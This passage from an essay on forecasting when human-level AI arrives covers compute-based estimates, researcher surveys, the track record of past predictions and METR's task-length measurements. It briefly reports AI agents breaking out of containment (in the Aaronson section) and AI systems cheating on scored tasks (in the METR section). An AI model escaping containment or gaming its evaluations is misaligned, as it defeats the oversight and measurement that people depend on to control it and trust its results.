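The new data correct the estimate of how fast AI is approaching the threshold, but the threshold's position is as uncertain as before, so the remaining anchor could still be wrong. If effective compute has kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it reached about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2026, which is past the middle of the lifetime anchor and several hundred times short of the next one. No AI has yet had an effect like that of the industrial revolution, so the lifetime figure was probably too low, and the others could be too.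 Growth this fast can't continue for long once training runs cost a noticeable share of GDP, and if the threshold is well beyond 10^35 FLOP, AI could still take decades to reach it.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's objection was partly right. No new approach had made the old measurements useless by early 2026. The closest was a method introduced around 2024, in which models use more computation while answering, and Alexander doesn't think it explains Cotra's error. But Yudkowsky had said that AI would come before 2050, either because the existing approach would succeed early or because someone would find a better one, and Alexander thinks he was right to expect it sooner.

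A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a less flattering explanation, that social pressure had determined the date of around 2050 and that Cotra would have adjusted some other number to reach it if she had got algorithmic progress right. Alexander doubted this, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time. The reader replied that Cotra's 2022 update had shortened the forecast by changing several other assumptions, which shows how much room she had to adjust it. Neither can prove the point, but the builder of a model with this many uncertain inputs has many chances to stop adjusting them when the answer looks reasonable.

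### Computing power for a world of workers

Erdil uses the brain to forecast when AI can do most of the work, rather than when someone can train the first capable model. He takes the same 10^15 FLOP per second per brain, which gives 8 × 10^24 for about eight billion people. If price trends continue, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 FLOP in 2045. Spending $10 trillion a year at that price would provide about 10^26 FLOP per second, roughly ten times the total for all human brains. In late 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together provided 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, equivalent to four million brains. Erdil considers 20 years a good default estimate of how long it will take for AI's work to overtake people's in economic importance.

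His comparison depends less on the speed of the brain than one might expect. To grow from the 2024 figure to 10^26 in 20 years, computing power would have to double about every 16 months. At that rate, computers would match all human brains around 2031 if a brain does 10^13 FLOP per second, around 2040 if it does 10^15, and around 2049 if it does 10^17. The level of spending matters more, since $10 trillion a year is about a hundred times what companies spent on NVIDIA's chips in 2024.

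The result depends on the assumption that AI will at first need at least as much computation as the people it replaces. Erdil argues that computers' advantage over people shrinks as tasks become more like ordinary human work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks that require many steps. He also expects agents to need more computation as their tasks get longer.

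Erdil accepts that AI should eventually become more productive than people for the same amount of computation, because a company can train a model once, copy it as often as it likes, and use the copies to replace its most productive workers first. But both reasons already applied in 2025, when AI's revenue per chip was only about as high as the world's average income per person.

Even if he is right, human-level AI could arrive much earlier than the date his comparison gives, because HLMI requires machines that can do every task more cheaply than people but doesn't require a machine for every person. At his 2045 price, running a machine at 10^15 FLOP per second for a year would cost about $100, so AI could undercut human wages long before there were enough chips to replace all eight billion people.

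## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Cotra and Erdil each had to choose several uncertain inputs for their models. Other researchers have instead asked large numbers of people when they expect human-level AI. In one of the first such polls, in 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer system with the intelligence of an adult human. Few expected it within ten years. The others divided fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, so the median answer was about 2022.

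In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked people to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The questionnaire is reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. About 170 people replied, including some of the most-cited authors in AI, and their median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

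### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four larger surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to everyone they could contact who had recently published in six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. The team asked some of them about HLMI and others about full automation of labour. The combined answers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, the dates were 2037 and 2116.

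| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. In the same periods, the date for full automation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Researchers probably did not learn enough about the 22nd century between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023 to justify such a change, but the date can move a long way when opinions change only modestly. In the 2023 results, the probability of full automation rises from 10% to 50% over 79 years, or about half a percentage point a year, so if everyone became 10 points more optimistic, the median date would move by about 20 years.

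Grace and colleagues also used a less direct method. They asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it, and extrapolated. An area that had covered 40% of the distance in 10 years, for example, would need another 15 years at the same rate. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for full automation of labour. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because each researcher judged one area, and human-level AI can't arrive until the slowest area reaches human level.

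AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

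### Why similar questions got such different answers

Respondents to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dated HLMI and full automation of labour 69 years apart, although the two should nearly coincide. The survey asked different participants each question, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers.

Only the HLMI question assumed that no disaster disrupts science. That could explain part of the gap, but surely not most of it. Researchers estimated a 50% chance of HLMI and roughly a 17% chance of full automation by 2047. For disasters alone to account for the difference, researchers would have to expect one to prevent full automation in about two thirds of the cases where it would otherwise have happened by then.

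The preceding questions seem a more likely cause. Respondents were asked about HLMI directly, but before they gave a date for full automation, they had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that they thought would be among the last. Someone who has just thought about midwives, for example, will probably give a later date than someone who has just read the words "every task". If so, the later date may be the more thoughtful one, since full human-level AI has to include the hardest work. But a difficult example can also mislead people into considering whether mothers would accept a robot midwife, which they were told to ignore in both questions. The surveys can't show which group's dates were more accurate.

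It also matters whether respondents supplied years or probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median raw answers from 2023.

| | Respondents who supplied years | Respondents who supplied probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

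After curve fitting and averaging, people who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues found the same effect in 2016 and 2022, and it also appears in questions about single occupations. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked for the year the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier.

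These results may mean that most researchers have no settled forecast and make one up when asked. Adamczewski allows for something similar, saying that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable rather than divided. How much this matters depends on the period considered. The two groups' dates for HLMI, 2040 and 2057, are both well within the far future. But for the 10 years after the survey, respondents who were asked for probabilities gave a median of 10%, while the other group's medians imply roughly 25%.

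### From answers to a curve

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This curve has only two adjustable numbers, too few to match three points exactly, and some of the fits were bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski instead used more flexible curves that pass through all three points. This made almost no difference to the overall result, since most of the original fits were acceptable.

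How the curves are combined makes a large difference. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, and Adamczewski took the median. If five researchers put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 80% and 95%, the mean is 38% and the median is 10%. A few enthusiasts pull the mean above the median for early dates, and a few sceptics pull it below the median for late dates.

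He considered other methods and found them unusable. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few respondents gave enormous numbers, which raised the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation to 784,000 years. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. If two people say 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%. If the lower answer is 0.1% instead, it gives 1.0%, while the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. But many researchers gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer makes the geometric mean 0% or 100% too.

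Adamczewski also merged the two questions, giving the answers to each equal weight. He regards HLMI and full automation of labour as two descriptions of the same event.

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation puts the median for full automation at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

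He would rather people quoted the 20% and 80% dates, 2048 and 2103, than the year in the middle. A single date doesn't show how unsure the researchers are, and readers can choose the date that suits them. He looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both, so people who hear about the survey second-hand will mostly hear the earlier date.

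His range is a better summary than 2047, but it looks more precise than it is. He points out that taking the median always produces a more confident curve than taking the mean, and he has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. Merging the questions is also debatable. If they describe the same event, the merged date is a compromise between the answers to two wordings, and there is no particular reason to expect the true date to lie halfway between them.

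The year 2843 matters more for a forecast covering two centuries. The mean probability of full automation of labour is still below 80% in 2226, the end of the far-future period, mainly because a minority of researchers gave very low probabilities even for distant dates. The median respondent's probability is above the mean by 2200, and by 2500 a majority consider full automation nearly certain. Anyone using the survey to forecast the next two centuries therefore has to judge how much weight the most sceptical answers deserve.

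### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same group of people. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the project as a response to public debates that rarely produce forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events.

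The panel gave its dates for AGI in April and May 2026, on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so multiplying the probability attached to each date by 0.8 gives the overall chance for that date.

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

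The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date is about 2057. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies a 40% overall chance by then.

These conversions are approximate, partly because the two medians may come from different people. In a hypothetical panel of three, the first member gives AGI a 50% chance this century and, if it comes, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. The second gives 80% and 20%, and the third gives 100% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 16% and 90%, so the median is 25%. The real panel's answers could be higher or lower than those in the table. The estimate of 2057 also assumes that the probability rises steadily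 between 2050 and 2065.

The institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. This gives the question a clear answer, but that date may differ from when AGI arrives. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument over whether it exists, should answer 2050.

This kind of wording has already caused a misunderstanding. An earlier question asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most closely matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported as a 23% chance that the world would match the scenario. The institute had presented the result in a similar way and, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, corrected its report after readers objected. The two readings can differ widely, because panelists who all expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario may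 also be certain that the majority will choose another one.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how large AI's effects would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture, as a technology of the millennium, and an 11% chance that it would rank higher still, with the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the panel's dates, though the two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is a mean and the second comes from medians. They are compatible if AI can change the world on that scale before it can beat skilled professionals in every non-physical occupation. In that case, we should expect transformative AI somewhat sooner than the panel's AGI dates suggest.

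### Who answers, and how carefully

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Grace's *FAQ* for AI Impacts argues that this is normal or better for a survey sent to that many people. An analysis of 199 surveys suggested that the expected response rate is about 10% when a survey is sent to more than 20,000 people.

A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To limit this risk, the team offered payment, often $50, and described the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Of the differences the team could measure, the most relevant to dates was that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to reply and expected HLMI earlier. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly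 earlier date.

A bigger weakness is that respondents probably give each answer little thought. The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes, so the question about HLMI probably gets a minute or two. Only about 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Publishing in machine learning also doesn't require skill at forecasting or knowledge of wars, laws and chip factories. Grace accepts that the answers are rough estimates, but replies that policymakers have to act on somebody's guess, and that the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses behind a decision.

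Forecasting sites attract people who put in more effort. On Metaculus, anyone can make a forecast, revise it as news arrives and get a score once the answer is known. Prediction markets reward accuracy in a similar way, and Sarma and colleagues place the markets' central estimates in the 2030s. But such dates often refer to an easier target than HLMI. Metaculus's best-known AGI question asks for a single system that can pass a long and hostile Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), assemble a complicated model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. Scoring also does little to improve forecasts of distant dates, since nobody taking part will be scored on a forecast for 2150.

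The people who have thought most about the subject are often the least representative. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers concerned with AI safety and threats to human survival completed a survey for the Summit on Existential Security and let the organisers share their answers. Many people enter that field because they already believe very powerful AI may come soon, and someone who expected it in 300 years would have less reason to join. The answers show what well-informed people in the field think, but agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

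*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with adults in the United States. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

Anthropic's staff may know more, since they work with the newest models every day, but they also chose to join a company whose success depends on rapid progress. The two groups also do different jobs. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. A software developer and a shelf stocker could agree about every future model and still give very different answers about their own work. Neither question is about human-level AI, since a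 machine might make a great discovery in chemistry long before it could do every kind of job.

### Disagreement between individuals

The published charts of the AI Impacts results show a narrow band around the combined curve. The band shows uncertainty about the average, which is small because so many people answered, not how much individuals differ. In Adamczewski's merged data, the middle half of respondents gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of full automation by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. Part of the spread comes from the different wordings, but researchers disagree widely even when they answer the same question in the same form. Among those who gave a probability of HLMI within 40 years, 15% answered 10% or lower and another 15% answered 95% or higher.

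The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is divided too. Wladawsky-Berger reports that, in 2025, the most optimistic quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. The panel as a whole expected slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who had predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

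Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found no significant difference in how accurately the two groups had predicted that year's progress. Short-term predictions may not settle which group is right, because forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much work will remain after AI has mastered the tests. Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, disagree about that remaining work.

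Researchers disagree most about full automation of labour. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, near 0% and near 100%. Grace and colleagues' average for 2100 is a little under 50%, though few of the researchers would have given that figure themselves.

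## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have now passed. The outcomes show how far wrong well-informed people have been, and in which direction, but not whether today's researchers are right to answer near 0% or near 100%.

### Early optimism about human-level AI

In the best-known failed forecast, Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many old AI predictions, dates it to 1960. Either way, the deadline passed about 40 years ago.

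Simon did not expect everyone to be out of work. In the same passage he wrote that people would keep their greatest advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in services where they deal with each other face to face. He was forecasting what machines could do regardless of cost, which is an easier target than HLMI, but machines still did not reach it in the time he predicted. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40.

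Between 1959 and 1970, I. J. Good pushed his forecast back by about 15 years. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. In 1962 he expected one in 1978, and by 1970 he was predicting an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994.

Muehlhauser thinks that later writers have exaggerated the optimism of this period. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the same article misnamed Alan Turing as "Ronald". In 1977 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, estimated that success would take between five and 500 years. In Michie's 1972 poll, 42% of the computer scientists correctly expected to wait more than 50 years.

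### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic quotes him as adding that it might take ten.

Ten years later, the United States had a shortage of radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that their number had grown by about 10% and their average pay had reached $571,000. Of the 7,469 radiology jobs on offer in May 2026, 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

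In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Joshua Gans, an economist who heard the speech, separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. Gans considers the forecast, that AI would take over diagnosis from scans, to be within Hinton's expertise. The advice to stop training radiologists also depended on things outside that expertise. For example, American public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Imaging became cheaper and faster, partly because of AI, and radiologists' case loads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Radiologists also consult other doctors, monitor patients and perform procedures, so they can use the time software saves them on scans for the rest of their job.

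Hinton's forecast about the task was also too early, by his own account. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that in 2025 he admitted he had overestimated the speed of progress and thought too narrowly about image analysis.

A forecast of HLMI concerns only what is feasible, so payment rules and rising demand don't count against it, but the parts of a radiologist's work that machines still can't do count fully. Radiology is a real example of the tax accountant's problem, in which a machine does most of the tasks but the occupation remains. Smith (2025), in *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*, suggests that the engineers who build AI are more confident than anyone that it will eliminate many jobs. They know best what a model can do, but they may know very little about a radiologist's daily work.

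### Always twenty years away

People often joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tested this against a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the middle of a range or the median answer to a survey.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of 50 years were common. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive. They had expected this, because people become good at forecasting when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting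 human-level AI had ever had such quick feedback.

They also tested the theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory failed, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, but not who was an expert. One of the methods listed was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition, without further argument. Armstrong and Sotala accepted that they had probably misread this label. Kurzweil and Moravec, among others, had ended up on both sides of the comparison because they gave their reasons on some occasions but not on others. Armstrong then re-sorted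 the predictions by the forecaster's field.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The predictions still cluster, but they come mainly from people who had chosen to work on AGI or to write about the future. AI Impacts suspects that published predictions are biased toward early dates, partly because optimistic ones are more likely to be published. The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts collected this way came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and the subjects of one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. And since each survey counts as one prediction, a poll of 67 computer scientists has the same weight as one futurist's forecast.

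A forecaster who says "20 years" every year may be reasoning consistently. Someone who believes that human-level AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already arrived, should always give a median of 20 years. But at that rate there was only a 9% chance of getting from 1956 to 2026 without human-level AI, so the long wait is a reason to doubt the rate.

A more basic limitation of the database is that, until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its date can be proved wrong only by being too early, so all 15 failed forecasts had to be too optimistic. Finding out whether forecasters are ever too pessimistic requires looking at things AI has already done.

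### Forecasts that were too late

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. Both underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored significantly higher than expected on three standard tests, including one of mathematics, and that superforecasters underestimated progress most.

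Todd found the same pattern in October 2026, when he scored his own forecasts and other people's. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the AI companies' hype. He joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and began making formal forecasts. The table includes some of these, along with two that most forecasters shared. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The research group METR's 80% task time horizon is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

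| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% task time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

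Todd had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, yet AI came within three points of his 2030 figure more than three years early. He did better on the task time horizon, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 still looked reasonable in October. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he blames his misses partly on often choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the new one because he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He also thinks he misjudged percentages. A rise in score from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

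Todd judged that the heads of AI companies were among the few people who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Nobody has tested whether the same ratio holds over longer periods, where the error would no longer be small. If it applied to Amodei's forecast of two or three years, the wait would be two to nine years.

Forecasters don't always underestimate test scores. Epoch AI reports that 421 people who predicted AI's progress in 2025 gave a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, when the result was 82%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems (88%, when the result was 81%). The respondents were unusual in that half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Some also answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model,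 which happened while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's score of 24% on FrontierMath had already beaten the median forecast that earlier respondents gave for the end of 2025.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Its authors grade it by the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. If the scenario reaches some level of AI after 12 months and the world takes 16, the pace is 75%. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the figure to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were averaged.

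That is a good result for a forecast that many people considered absurd, but the scenario's writers graded it themselves. In August they also dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, and some of the apparent acceleration may come from that change. One of the dropped predictions had been a clear miss, with a forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified when the best model scored 74.5%. The writers had also expected the Chinese government to consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and public concern about AI to grow much more than it did. Most importantly, the grades so far don't cover the scenario's most dramatic events, from fully automated programming to superintelligence, which it places in 2027.

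### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of forecasts

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", which takes a fairly predictable amount of work and money, from progress by insight, which is hard to date. Their example of the second kind was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The only clue they could offer about its timing was that such an old problem would probably not be solved soon.

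On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, verified it. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which AI Impacts' respondents had given a median date of about 2054. The proof came about 28 years before that date and less than two years after they answered the question.

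People who were following AI much more closely did little better. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that only days before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution in 2035, and that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. In July, the Metaculus forecast was still in the 2040s. Mowshowitz thinks these figures slightly exaggerate the error, because many users don't update their forecasts. But Todd, who did think about the question, had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. The expert panel's 2025 forecast looks better. Murphy and colleagues report that the panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040.

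People had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance. In 2024 the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". This makes one sceptical objection much weaker here than it was for AI's earlier successes, when it was fair. The objection is that, with thousands of open problems to choose from, AI is bound to solve some that happen to suit it, and people then marvel at those.

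Häggström thinks the proof makes it more likely that AI will be able to take over AI research within months, since mathematics and AI research draw on similar abilities. Yudkowsky makes a more limited argument, that the methods behind the proof should work for anything that can definitely be tested. A computer can check every line of a proof, but nothing comparable can check whether an accountant gave a client the right advice. The proof is therefore a much stronger test of forecasts about checkable work than of forecasts about HLMI.

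The surprise also changed forecasts for P versus NP, another Millennium problem. Within about a week, the odds on a prediction market that somebody would resolve it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but considered the jump an overreaction.

### Scott Aaronson, 2008 and 2026

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to a book by Kurzweil, who expected AI and other technologies to let people transcend biology by about 2045. Aaronson doubted that this would happen before 2045 "or even 2300". He guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia. He has since abandoned that forecast and written down his reasons.

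His main reason came from his experience of hard problems. Mathematicians had sometimes solved the hardest ones, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the greatest mathematicians had been unable to judge how far they were from a solution. He preferred to work on easier questions that somebody would have to answer first. He had also done some AI research, including programming robots to play football, and it had left him with the impression of an exciting field with a very long way to go.

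Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance for knowledge that AI was far away. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked 50 years off or impossible even when they were five years off. This criticism of Aaronson's argument seems right. Not knowing how far away AI is gives someone a reason to forecast a wide range of dates, including early ones, but no reason to think it is especially far off.

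In September 2026, an OpenAI model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the motion of fluids. A week later, Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalled that 20 years earlier sceptics like him used to say that if AI were ever going to take over the world, there would be plenty of warning, and the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved Millennium problems. Both had now happened, so he described his new position as the sceptical one of 2006, updated for the evidence, and expressed it as a long written scream. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he had been wrong. He no longer expects anyone to need him to prove another theorem.

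Machines cannot yet do every kind of human work, and he mentioned that he still unloads the dishwasher himself. So, strictly speaking, his guess of centuries or millennia has not been proven wrong. He abandoned it because the warning signs he had asked for appeared within two decades.

### Tests, jobs and centuries

Forecasters have often expected AI to reach particular test scores and solve mathematical problems later than it did, but have predicted too early that machines would replace people. A plausible reason is that developers can train a model repeatedly on work that a computer can mark, whereas a job includes many things that nobody has thought to test. Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, recalls that people in the 1990s expected spreadsheets to replace accountants. The software took over the routine calculations, and accountants moved into more complex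 advisory work.

There are exceptions. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment by now. Forecasters have also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which no test measures. And the choice of cases exaggerates the contrast, since people write about the Riemann hypothesis because AI proved it and about radiologists because they are still employed.

For predicting full human-level AI, forecasters' mistakes about jobs matter at least as much as their mistakes about tests. The date of HLMI depends on the tasks that machines master last, and these are unlikely to be the ones with the clearest scores. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath years earlier than forecast, which is a reason to expect HLMI sooner, but not by the same number of years.

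Simon's forecast was more than 40 years too early, and those of the researchers in the 2024 survey were 28 years too late. A forecast that names a single year in the next decade could therefore be wrong by several times the length of the wait. Errors of this size matter less over two centuries, but nobody has a track record with forecasts that long. The longest forecasts anyone can check so far are the 50-year answers to Michie's poll. A hundred-year forecast from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, had anyone made one, could not be checked until 2056.

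## Measured trends in what AI can do

Herbert Simon and I. J. Good had little to extrapolate from except their own impressions. Forecasters now have regular measurements of what AI can do, some going back to 2019, and many of today's earliest predicted dates come from extrapolating them. The measurements show how fast AI is improving on some scale. To get a date, a forecaster also has to choose which point on that scale counts as human-level AI, and the measurements don't determine that choice.

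### How METR measures the length of tasks

In early 2025, AI was improving quickly but couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that AI systems usually had the skill for each step but failed to string many steps together. METR therefore began to rate them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It found that the time a task takes a human expert strongly predicts whether AI will succeed at it.

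METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it got a good score by cheating.

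METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the AI's chance of success at each task length. One way to write it is

*P*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

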